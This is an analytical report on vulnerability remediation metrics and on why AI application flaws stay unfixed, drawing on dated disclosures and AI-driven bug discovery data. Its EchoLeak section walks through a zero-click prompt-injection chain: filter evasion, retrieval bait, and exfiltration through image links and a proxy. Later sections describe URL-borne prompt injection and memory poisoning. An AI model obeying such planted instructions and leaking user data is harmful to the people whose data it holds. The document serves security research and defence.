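Cobalt calls half-life the best single measure of remediation. It is better than an average over closed findings, but it describes only one point on the curve. Two organisations can each fix half their findings in 10 days, after which one fixes the rest within a month and the other leaves them open for years. People also misread half-life as an average. Cobalt's page for its 2026 AI report says that slow organisations leave findings open for an "average" of 249 days, but 249 days is their half-life, so half of their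 findings were still open after that time.

### Findings that the company decides not to fix

Some findings leave the queue without a fix. An owner may accept the risk, perhaps because the feature earns more than the flaw is likely to cost. A vendor may mark a report "will not fix", as some do with jailbreaks. Treating these findings as censored would be a mistake, even though work on them has stopped and their time to fix is unknown.

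A finding should not be treated as censored once the company has decided to leave the flaw alone. Censoring means only that observation has ended, and the team may still fix the flaw. The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that a censored finding would have gone on to close at the usual rate, which is false for a flaw the company has chosen not to fix.

If two of the ten findings left the data on day 15 because the owner accepted the risk, an analyst who treats them as censored gets the same table as before and estimates that the team fixes 46.7% of findings within 90 days. But in this case the status of all ten findings is known. The team fixed four, or 40%, the owner accepted the risk of two, and four are undecided.

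A team could exploit the mistake on a larger scale. Suppose the two young findings are censored as they were originally, and the team accepts the risk of the four hard findings on day 1 and treats them as censored too. Six findings then remain under observation. The share still open falls to 5/6 on day 5 and to 4/6 on day 10. After the two young findings leave on day 15, only two remain, so the share halves to 1/3 on day 20 and reaches zero on day 30. The team would report a half-life of 20 days and no findings open after a month, while attackers could still use all four hard findings. Counting the accepted findings as closed would be just as misleading, because it gives an average of (5 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 8.6 days.

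Statisticians handle this by treating a fix and an acceptance as competing outcomes and estimating a share for each. Return to the original table and let the owner accept one of the four long-open findings on day 40. Just before that day, an estimated 53.3% of findings have had no outcome, and four are under observation. The acceptance moves a quarter of the 53.3% into its own category:

- Fixed by day 90: 46.7%
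- Risk accepted: 53.3% × 1/4 = 13.3%
- Undecided: 53.3% × 3/4 = 40%

The three shares add up to 100%, and a reader can see how much of the apparent progress came from repairs. In the exposure measure, an accepted finding should still count as open, up to the cap, because accepting a flaw does not stop an attacker. Switching off the vulnerable application does end the exposure, but it should be a separate category because nobody repaired anything.

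Separating accepted risks from findings still awaiting a fix may matter a good deal for AI. Cobalt's LLM report says that many organisations accept the risk of leaving certain LLM vulnerabilities unresolved, sometimes without a conscious decision. It doesn't say how its 21% resolution rate treats findings whose risk a client has formally accepted. If clients deliberately accepted many of the other 79%, extra engineers would not have raised the rate much.

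Sistany recommends that a named person accept each release's remaining findings in writing, with a date for reconsidering them. On that date, an accepted finding should return to the undecided group. He also warns that good records of deferred repairs take less work to produce than the repairs themselves, and that a company may come to offer the records as a substitute.

### Remediation coverage

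Survival estimates need dates, which companies rarely publish. Sistany proposes a simpler measure that a buyer could request from any software vendor:

coverage = vulnerabilities remediated ÷ vulnerabilities identified

He calls the share of identified flaws that a vendor fixes before release "release coverage". The residue is the number of flaws that the vendor knows about and has decided to ship. A vendor that identifies 100 flaws and fixes 60 before release has release coverage of 60% and a residue of 40.

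Many companies already track a similar ratio each month across everything they run. Sistany ties it to a release because an open finding on a security team's dashboard is work that someone still has to do, whereas an open finding at release means somebody has looked at it and decided to ship anyway.

AI services often have no release in this sense, since a developer can change a system prompt at any time. For continuously updated software, Sistany would put the dividing line at the point where a person approves a change, such as the approval that moves it into production. A company that lets developers edit prompts without approval would need to add an approval step.

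Sistany counts a finding as identified only after someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and tied it to the release in question. He excludes raw scanner output because a company running five overlapping scanners would otherwise get a worse figure than one running a single scanner well. He does not count mitigation as remediation, so a mitigated finding stays in the residue. He adds that nobody can compare two coverage figures without knowing which convention was used for each.

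Choosing whether to pool findings or compare organisations needs the same care. Cobalt reports for 2026 that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, while Cobalt's clients together resolved 52% of all findings over five years. Severity explains part of the difference, but counting by organisation rather than by finding can also change the result. If nine companies each fix 9 of 10 findings and a tenth fixes 40 of 200, the typical company fixes 90%, but the ten together fix 121 of 290, or 42%.

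#### Why the open findings are not a random sample

Sistany argues that a vendor with 60% coverage has probably removed less than 60% of the danger. Teams weigh the effort of a repair against the severity of the flaw, so easier fixes go first. A repair is harder when it changes the architecture, crosses several components or touches something that the rest of the system depends on, and those properties also tend to make a flaw useful to an attacker. For example, an outdated library in code that never runs is easy to replace, but an attacker gains nothing from it. A misplaced boundary between two services exposes everything that relies on it and is hard to move.

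As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the 60 easy-to-fix flaws carries 1 unit of expected harm and each of the 40 hard-to-fix flaws carries 4. The total is 60 + 160 = 220 units, so fixing the 60 easy ones removes 60 ÷ 220, or 27%, of the expected harm.

Sistany admits that the effort needed to fix a flaw is only loosely related to its danger. A memory error in a program that reads untrusted files is usually easy to fix, yet attackers pay well for it. In an AI system, withdrawing a permission that an agent never needed may take an hour and protect every customer record. He therefore claims only that the unfixed findings lean towards architectural flaws. He infers this from how teams choose their work and does not measure what is in any backlog. Cobalt also thinks the hard AI findings are the ones left over, but it inferred this from the same combination of fast fixes and a low share of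 findings fixed.

If he is right, automated repair will reduce the number of open findings but make those that remain more dangerous on average. Tools do best on flaws that someone has already located and can reproduce, so they would clear those first. The list of remaining findings also becomes more sensitive. Sistany considers a tracker full of confirmed, unfixed flaws more valuable to an attacker than the source code, because the work of finding them is already done. For an AI product, such a tracker may contain attack prompts that still work on the live system. A vendor can disclose its coverage to buyers without showing them the list.

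#### Raising coverage by looking less

A vendor can raise its coverage by finding fewer flaws. Suppose 30 of the 100 findings came from a tool that tests for prompt injection, and the vendor fixed only 5 of those 30. If it drops the tool before the next release and otherwise does the same work, it will find 70 flaws and fix 55. Its coverage rises from 60% to 79%, although it has fixed fewer flaws and stopped looking for one of the most important kinds. Narrowing a scan's scope or raising a tool's confidence threshold for reporting flaws has the same effect.

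Sistany himself raises the objection that any measure that rewards a company for fixing a large part of what it finds also penalises it for looking hard. He traces this objection to Eric Rescorla, who asked in 2004 whether finding security holes is a good idea. Sistany does not think a better formula can solve the problem, so he proposes that vendors always report the ratio together with the scope and settings of the scans behind it. Readers could then see when a fall in coverage followed the addition of a new tool, or a rise followed the removal of one. He concedes that a vendor can still manufacture a good figure if it declares no scope, and suggests that auditors and buyers examine the record of settings first.

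This is a sensible reply, but it leaves the buyer with the difficult task of judging whether a list of tools and settings is adequate. That is harder for AI products because the result also depends on how often the tester repeats each attack. An injection that works in 5% of independent attempts has a 64% chance of turning up in 20 tries, but only a 5% chance in one. A vendor could halve its findings by cutting repetitions without changing its declared list of tools. A useful scope statement for an AI product would therefore have to include the attack methods, the number of attempts per attack and the model version tested.

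Coverage also leaves out time. A vendor that fixes 60% of its findings within a week of discovery has the same coverage at release as one that takes eleven months to make the same repairs. If the dates are available, a buyer would learn more from the estimated shares fixed, accepted and undecided at 30, 90 and 180 days after discovery, reported alongside the scope of testing.

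## Does the delay come from the organisation or from the flaw?

Counting every finding would show how long AI flaws stay open but not why, because repairs would be slow whether findings wait in queues or many flaws have no patch. To separate the two causes, an analyst needs cases where one changes while the other stays roughly the same, such as one kind of flaw at several vendors. A handful of dated disclosures and Cobalt's test results come closest to this.

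### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. It let an outsider steal data by sending one email, without the victim clicking on anything. Aim Security, an AI security company, discovered it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's safeguards.

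Microsoft's filter looked for emails that gave instructions to an AI, so the researchers worded theirs as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. They repeated the instructions under headings such as staff induction and leave of absence, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve the email when an employee asked about one of those subjects. The email told Copilot to take the most sensitive information it could see and add it to a web address. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The researchers used that format for an image, because browsers load images automatically. The browser would load images only from approved sites, so they sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address. An attacker could then read the stolen data in their own server's log.

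Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security problems around the flaw in May. Aim waited until the fix was complete and published its research on 11 June. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers.

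Gruss said the repair took five months, which he called "on the (very) high side". *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the final fix to May. Since the sources give only months, the fix took between 90 days (31 January to 1 May) and 150 days (1 January to 31 May).

Gruss said the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about it. He also blamed the design of AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted data together. The dates roughly separate these causes. At least 60 days passed between the report and the first attempted fix, and at most 60 more before the final one, so at least half of the delay came before the first attempt. Microsoft probably searched for the right teams in those early months, while the failed attempt in April suggests that the flaw was also technically hard to fix. But the early months also include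 whatever time engineers spent designing and testing the April fix, and neither company has said how long that was.

The time spent teaching the teams is hard to assign to either cause, because a better-organised company might have learned faster, but an ordinary flaw wouldn't have required any teaching. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks that people had already seen in a dozen products. If he is right, the relevant knowledge existed but hadn't reached the people who needed it, which makes the delay look more organisational.

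A backlog of other tickets is a less likely explanation. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, and a company would normally handle such a finding first. However, the record doesn't show when Microsoft assigned that rating. If it did so only after the teams understood the attack, the report could have waited behind less serious ones until then.

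The design of agents is also a weak explanation for how long the EchoLeak repair took, because Microsoft fixed the vulnerability without redesigning how Copilot reads text. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip the less common link format and images from outside content, and reported options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These changes work outside the model, and Gruss thinks a lasting solution needs a new design or controls added case by case. The design flaw better explains why researchers kept finding similar attacks.

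### Disclosures with dates

Varonis, a data security company, found three more ways to steal data through Microsoft's assistants. In each, the victim opened a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot ran a prompt hidden in the URL. *Reprompt* (2026) and *CoSnitch* (2026) describe attacks on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise.

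Two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT make a useful comparison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the first, ShadowLeak, worked much like EchoLeak. An email with invisible instructions made ChatGPT's research agent find private data in a user's Gmail account and visit an attacker's web address with the data attached. The second, found by the security company Aurascape, let users bypass safeguards in the temporary computers on which ChatGPT's agent mode runs, but didn't expose customer data.

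The finders' own posts often omit the date they reported the flaw. For Reprompt, that date comes from Red Hot Cyber, a security news site. For CoSnitch, Varonis gives December 2025 and Techzine gives November. Where a source gives only a month, the last column shows the shortest and longest possible intervals. A dash marks a date missing from these accounts.

| Flaw | Product | Reported | Acknowledged | First block | Fixed | Published | Report to fix |
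|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | – | April 2025 (incomplete) | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 90–150 days |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | – | – | Early August 2025 | – | About 30–70 days |
| Agent mode flaw | ChatGPT | 4 August 2025 | 4 August 2025 | – | By 18 August 2025 | – | At most 14 days |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 31 August 2025 | – | – | 13 January 2026 | January 2026 | 135 days |
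| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | November or December 2025 | – | February 2026 (partial) | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 230–290 days |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | – | – | – | By 4 June 2026 | 4 June 2026 (advisory), 15 June 2026 (research) | Unknown |

These six cases are a selected sample, so their average would not be representative. Four concern one vendor, and three of those come from one finder. Aim, Varonis and Aurascape all sell security products, so they have a reason to publicise striking flaws. Coordinated disclosure also keeps many unfixed flaws out of tables like this one. Public vulnerability records would not fill all the gaps. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reports that Reprompt received no CVE identifier. For SearchLeak, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) states that the company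 had already fully mitigated the flaw but does not give the date of the fix.

### Repeated flaws at Microsoft

Unfamiliarity with this kind of attack is unlikely to be the whole reason Microsoft took months to fix EchoLeak. If it were the main reason, later repairs should have been faster, but Reprompt took 135 days, which is within the range for EchoLeak, and CoSnitch took at least 230.

This is only weak evidence of poor organisation, though. Different staff may look after Copilot Personal, so the people who learned from EchoLeak may not have handled the later reports. The Varonis attacks also needed a click, which may have made them less urgent. CoSnitch combined three problems, one of which let a web page write an attacker's instructions into Copilot's permanent memory. Fixing all three could reasonably take longer than fixing one.

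Microsoft repaired CoSnitch in stages. In February 2026, according to Techzine, it stopped the web address from placing text directly in Copilot's input field. The one-click attack depended on that feature, so the change probably blocked it between one and four months after the report. The change would not have stopped the memory attack, which started from a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise. The complete fix took another six months.

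SearchLeak suggests that Microsoft may have repaired its products one at a time. When Varonis published Reprompt in January, it wrote that the flaw did not affect enterprise customers. By June it had found that Enterprise Search also treated text in a web address as instructions, which surprised its researchers. Checking every product for the same weakness after the first report might have revealed this sooner. Such a check is an organisational task that does not require solving prompt injection.

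The other parts of SearchLeak were also ordinary web flaws. Copilot made its output safe only after it had finished writing, when the browser had already loaded the attacker's image. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address, much as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Varonis says the attack needed every step, so Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing either of the web flaws, which programmers have known how to do for years. In cases like this, the lack of a patch for the model explains little of the delay.

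The flaw helps explain why the attacks return. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* goes too far in arguing that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak each bypassed protections that the previous fix was meant to establish, since Reprompt affected a different product from EchoLeak. But each repair closed one route and left a model that could still take a stranger's text as an instruction. A vendor could close every report within a month and still receive a similar one every quarter. Its time to fix would look good even if the underlying weakness had lasted for years.

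### The same kind of flaw at different vendors

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak are the most similar pair of flaws from different vendors. In both, an outsider's email could cause an assistant to collect private data and send it out in a web request. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about 30 to 70 days, while Microsoft took 90 to 150 days to fix EchoLeak. Both companies ran the affected service themselves, so neither had to wait for customers to install anything.

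The difference could be organisational. OpenAI makes both the model and the research agent, while Microsoft 365 Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 and drew on several Microsoft products, so Microsoft probably had to involve more teams. But timing may also have helped OpenAI. ShadowLeak's finders reported it around the time Aim published EchoLeak, so OpenAI's engineers may have had a public description of a similar attack. The two attacks also sent data out by different routes, and Microsoft may have had more routes to close.

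OpenAI's two cases reverse the comparison, with the same vendor but different flaws. OpenAI confirmed the agent mode flaw on the day it received the report and patched it within two weeks, roughly half the shortest time the ShadowLeak fix could have taken. That fits the idea that some flaws are harder to repair. But the dates come from Aurascape's press release, which praises OpenAI's response, and companies are more likely to issue such a release when the repair went well.

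Johann Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs, a series published on his blog Embrace the Red in August 2025, covered more vendors. His paper on the series, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, reports over two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities in coding agents. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) lists ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules among the products covered by mid-August, and describes the problems as classic prompt injection.

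Rehberger found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them all to the vendors. According to Embrace the Red, vendors fixed some flaws within days and ignored some reports for months. A few vendors stopped answering altogether, and some flaws still had no mitigation when the series began.

One person found all of these flaws in similar products at around the same time, so differences between testers can't explain why the responses varied. The ignored reports support the view that the delay comes from the organisation, because the difficulty of a repair doesn't matter until someone has responded to the report. *Agentic ProbLLMs*, the project's website, calls for faster triage and repair.

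There are two objections to this reading. A vendor that is unsure how to deal with prompt injection might stop replying because it has no fix to offer. The flaws also differed more than the name of the series suggests. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* includes an Anthropic tool that failed to check file paths properly, which a programmer can correct in the usual way, as well as prompt injections that ran commands in Amp Code and several ways to make Devin leak secrets. If most of the quick fixes were for flaws like the file path error, the flaws themselves would explain much of the variation in responses. Rehberger's announcement doesn't give the number of vendors that responded in each way, so it shows that responses varied widely but not how common long delays were.

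### What Cobalt's comparison can and cannot show

Cobalt's penetration tests cover far more findings than these disclosures and include flaws that clients never fixed. Clients had fixed 77.3% of serious findings in APIs but only 38.4% in AI applications. An obvious explanation is prompt injection, which affects AI applications but generally not APIs.

Joe Brinkley's post for Cobalt breaks the AI findings down by kind:

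| Kind of finding | Share of AI findings | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28% |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% |

Together these kinds make up just under 60% of AI findings. The rest may include conventional flaws, since Brinkley stresses that an AI application can still have all the weaknesses of an ordinary one.

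These numbers put a rough limit on how much of the gap prompt injection can explain. If the severity column gives the share of each kind of finding that Cobalt rated as serious, then serious prompt injections make up 37.6% × 34.4%, or about 13%, of all AI findings. Cobalt rated 32% of all AI findings as serious, so prompt injections would account for about 40% of the serious ones (13 ÷ 32).

If clients had fixed none of the serious prompt injections and fixed everything else at the API rate, they would have fixed 60% × 77.3%, or about 46%, of serious AI findings. They actually fixed 38.4%, so prompt injection can explain at most about 31 points of the 39-point gap, and the other 8 or so must come from something else. Prompt injection explains less if clients fixed some of those flaws, as they presumably did.

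The estimate assumes that the breakdown and the share fixed describe the same tests, which Brinkley doesn't make clear. Organisations also may not be to blame for the other 8 points, because excessive agency can be hard to repair without removing a feature, and newer findings have had less time to close.

Cobalt compares findings that differ in both the type of flaw and the team responsible for fixing it. A company's APIs often belong to engineers with an established routine for security repairs, while its chatbot may belong to a new team that depends on an outside supplier. If the chatbot's findings stay open longer, either difference could be the reason. The breakdown by type of flaw can't separate the two explanations, because it shows what testers found but not which findings each team fixed.

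A better test would compare different flaws within one team. Suppose a bank's API team fixes 80% of its SQL injection findings within 90 days. If the bank's chatbot team fixes 75% of its SQL injection findings in that time but only 20% of its prompt injections, the flaw is the likely cause, because the chatbot team is nearly as good as the API team at ordinary repairs. If the chatbot team fixes only 25% of its SQL injection findings, the bank should look first at how that team works. Cobalt's records may contain enough cases for this comparison, but its published totals don't separate them.

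### Dates that would settle the question

Such a comparison would show which cause matters more, but not which stages take the most time. Measuring that requires a date for every stage of each finding from report to retest, including when a team accepted it and when work on the repair began. The record should also name the layer that the team repaired, from the system prompt to the architecture. Failed attempts need dates too, because EchoLeak would look like one long wait if the April attempt were left out.

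Current public records fall well short of this. The EchoLeak record shows when Microsoft reserved the identifier (9 April 2025) and when the record was published (11 June), but not when the flaw was reported or fixed. The GCVE website that hosts the record measures how long a flaw went unpatched from the earliest discovery or report date, or from the publication date if it has neither. For EchoLeak, it would have to use the publication date, which came after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

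Full records could help show whether the delay comes mainly from queues or from the flaws themselves. If queues are the main problem, most of the time should fall before anyone starts work or between a finished repair and its release. The time taken for the same type of repair should also vary widely between companies. If the flaws are the main problem, most of the time should fall between the start of work and a passed retest, with several failed attempts along the way. Retraining and redesign should also take much longer than changing a permission at nearly every company.

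Some days would still be hard to classify, including those Microsoft's teams spent learning what EchoLeak was. Vendors could record the time spent understanding a flaw separately and see whether it shrinks with each similar report. If it does, training and better communication between teams should shorten the next repair.

Vendors hold most of these dates and have little reason to publish the unflattering ones, but finders can supply some themselves. After reporting an attack, a researcher could repeat it daily on her own test account, along with a reworded version, to see when the original stops working and whether the reworded one still gets through.

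## Does faster discovery widen the gap?

If testers find flaws faster than anyone can repair them, the backlog grows. The best data on this come from ordinary software, where AI systems now find flaws in large numbers. There is much less public data on jailbreaks and prompt injections.

The gap can grow if more flaws are open, a smaller share get fixed, or each repair takes longer. In ordinary software, the number of open flaws appears to be rising fast, but the trends in the share fixed and the repair time depend on whose flaws an analyst counts and when timing begins.

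### Ten years of public records

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect is *SoK*, a November 2026 preprint by Amine Lbath and colleagues at NIST and two universities. It has not yet been peer reviewed. The researchers gathered 503 statements by AI laboratories, vendors, maintainers, government agencies and academics about what AI discovery would lead to. They drew seven predictions from these statements and compared them with public records, including more than 300,000 CVE records published since 2018, Chrome's bug tracker and the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

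Discovery has sped up. The CVE list gained 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. AI probably explains part of the increase, but the records don't show how much, because most don't name a tool and only 2,290 of those from 2026 name an AI system as the finder. Records that vendors issue for their own software grew 2.8-fold, while those from outside researchers and bounty programmes grew 1.6-fold. The researchers take this as a sign that owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

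Repair times barely changed. The researchers measured them using advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to release a fix. They sampled 1,417 of its 14,738 advisories, including some from every quarter. The median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter had the highest quarterly median, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases.

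This is good evidence that AI discovery has not yet slowed the repairs that vendors complete through this programme. It is weaker evidence about the flaws that AI finds, because none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The figures also exclude unfixed cases, so a growing backlog could go undetected. The 120-day limit may itself keep the median steady, because a vendor that plans around the limit will tend to finish shortly before it, however many reports it has.

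Chrome's tracker does include reports credited to AI systems, and Google fixed those in 16 to 26 days. Its median for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The AI-credited reports may have come with better evidence or described simpler flaws, so the difference doesn't prove that AI reports are easier to act on. But the drop in the median for outside reports since 2023 shows that a well-staffed vendor can get faster while reports increase.

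### Reports sent to outside maintainers

The picture is worse for programmes that send large numbers of reports to software they don't own. *SoK* compares several of them:

| Programme | How reports reach the owner | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Automated testing within the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero | Curated reports | 376 | 351 | 93% |
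| Big Sleep | Curated reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot | Bulk reports | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk reports | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | Bulk reports | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk reports | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk reports | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

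Owners fixed 58 to 94% of curated reports but only 5 to 26% of bulk ones. Perhaps finders should send fewer, better reports, but these programmes differ in too many other ways for the table to prove it.

One difference between the rows is how long owners had to fix vulnerabilities. The Project Zero row covers reports from 2019 to 2021 and counts fixes up to February 2022, so some owners had more than two years. Anthropic was still sending reports in November 2026, when the researchers counted fixes for the vulnerabilities it had reported. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot rows avoid this problem by counting only fixes within 90 days, but they can't be compared directly with the cumulative rows.

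The reports also differ in quality and importance. A report that turns out to be wrong gives maintainers nothing to fix, and Anthropic's direct reports had no independent check. A maintainer may also reasonably leave a minor flaw for later. Low fix rates for bulk reports are not new. The syzbot and OSS-Fuzz figures come from automated testing that predates AI discovery, and syzbot's fix rate is about the same as the rate for Anthropic's reviewed reports.

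### Flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model can find and exploit software flaws. The company also uses it and other Claude models to scan open-source software, and publishes running totals of the results (Anthropic, 2026). Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves an early set of these totals, and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* adds the number of reports that maintainers had acknowledged by then.

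| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws per patch | 16.5 | 8.1 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The security company Tuskira calculated the ratio of 16.5 to 1 from the May totals. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, Tuskira put discovery at about 25 verified flaws a day and repair at about 1.5. But "verified" overstates what was known about the reports. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published the same day as the totals, says Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 1,596 reports without further assessment.

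The ratio was also bound to be high so early in the programme, because many maintainers had only just received their reports. By November it had halved, but the number of unpatched flaws had nearly tripled. Over those 164 days, the reported total grew by about 21 a day and the patched total by about 3. The gap therefore narrowed when measured by the share of flaws patched, but widened when measured by the number still open.

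The two columns aren't perfectly comparable. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that Anthropic found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them in November, which lowers that month's ratio slightly without any new patches. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release without an advisory, which would raise the ratio. "Patched" here means only that the maintainer has released a fix, so many users may still be running the old version.

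Anthropic's reviewed reports were five times as likely to have a patch as its direct ones (25% against 5%). Age probably doesn't explain this, since a slightly larger share of the direct reports dated from before 22 May. Severity may explain much of it. In the May figures, Mythos Preview rated 355 of the 467 reviewed reports (76%) high or critical, compared with 175 of the 1,129 direct reports (about 15%). If maintainers handled the most serious reports first, the patch rates would have differed widely even if review had no effect.

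Anthropic also said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then, so an average over completed patches leaves out the other 455. It also can't include any repair that takes longer than the few months the programme had been running.

#### Where the reports wait

Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. By November, security firms had examined 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those examined as real. Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws, for lack of capacity. Faster review would shift the backlog to maintainers, some of whom have already asked Anthropic to slow down. Tuskira found that maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so most of the delay comes after someone has read it.

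Companies repairing their own code have done better. Anthropic reports that customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes the speed largely to those companies owning the code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But it doesn't say how many flaws the customers found, so the share they fixed is unknown.

Outsiders have had to take most of these numbers on trust. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in how few flaws had patches and objected that the company would not release the details. Anthropic's dashboard partly addresses this objection by publishing a hash for each finding, a code computed from the finding's details. When the details come out, anyone can recompute the code and check that Anthropic hasn't altered them. The ledger also records discovery and patch dates, so outsiders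 could eventually estimate how long the published flaws stayed open, but they can't check the flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet revealed.

The severity ratings may also be unreliable. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* reports that the security vendor Echo examined 27 flaws that Anthropic had made public and found that only one of the eight initially rated critical deserved that rating. Anthropic's own figures are more favorable, with reviewers confirming that 62% of the flaws Mythos Preview had rated high or critical belonged to one of those two levels. If Echo is even partly right, maintainers who trust the ratings will sometimes interrupt urgent work for flaws that could have waited.

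### What cheap discovery does to the cost of a fix

Finding a flaw is only part of the cost of removing it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of producing, proving, prioritising and fixing security flaws. They argue that AI makes unverified reports cheap and so moves the bottleneck to the people who check reports, review patches and release them. Their model gives the cost of each accepted fix as

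cost per fix = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × s)

where G is the cost of generating candidate flaws, V of checking them, R of preparing the repair with its tests and explanation, and T of the maintainers' triage, review and release work. N is the number of candidates and s is the share that are genuine.

As an invented example, suppose a model generates 1,000 candidate flaws at $10 each, and 30% of them are genuine. Checking each candidate takes two hours. For each genuine flaw, preparing the repair takes five hours and the maintainer's work takes four. All labor costs $100 an hour.

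| | Starting case | Candidates cost nothing | 90% of candidates are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine flaws | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| Cost per fix | $1,600 | $1,567 | $1,133 |
| Total human hours | 4,700 | 4,700 | 10,100 |
| Of which maintainers' hours | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3,600 |

Making the candidates free lowers the cost of a fix by only 2%. Making them more accurate lowers it by 29% but triples the work for maintainers, because they now have 900 real flaws to fix. If they had only 1,200 hours to spare, they would still fix only 300 of them. Better discovery can therefore lower the cost of each fix while leaving more flaws waiting to be fixed.

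Something like this may have happened to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *SoK* reports that only about 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were valid, but that by October 2026 its maintainer was describing a high volume of good ones. A maintainer can close a bad report once he has spotted the mistake, but he has to write, test and release a fix for a good one. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of curl's bug bounty and of a HackerOne programme for open-source software to there being more reports than capacity to handle them.

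AI can also help with repairs. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, scanned 3,915 open-source projects with an automated system and found 14,090 new flaws. The system also drafts a patch and a report for each flaw. Mozilla put the 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview for Firefox 150 through a similar pipeline. Pesoli and colleagues describe that pipeline as connecting discovery to bug tracking, patch checking and release. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security flaws from all sources in April 2026.

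Sistany doubts that better patch-writing will close the gap. Some research systems write plausible patches for over 80% of flaws in tests, but those flaws had already been located, and a patch counts as plausible if it stops the original attack and passes the existing tests. He thinks most of the effort goes into working out what else a change might break, adapting it to older versions and scheduling its release, though he admits he knows of no published breakdown of repair effort that would settle the point. Evidence against his view is growing. OpenAI runs an automated repair pipeline for selected partners, and *SoK* reports that only 0.53% of its fixes had to be reversed. If that rate holds up elsewhere, AI could take over some of the review as well as the writing.

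### Installing patches that already exist

Once a maintainer releases a patch, every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Verizon, the American telecoms company, covers this stage in its yearly report on data breaches. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied had fully remediated 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Sistany adds that the share of flaws left untouched rose from 12% to 16%.

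AI discovery can't have caused this decline, because Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI discovery. But the data show what happens when the workload grows for another reason. The median organisation had 11 of these flaws to patch a year earlier and, according to the Center for Internet Security, about 50% more in 2025. Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16.5 come to about four flaws. Multiplying a median by an overall share gives only a rough estimate, but it is what one would expect if organisations could complete a fixed number of repairs and the rest piled up.

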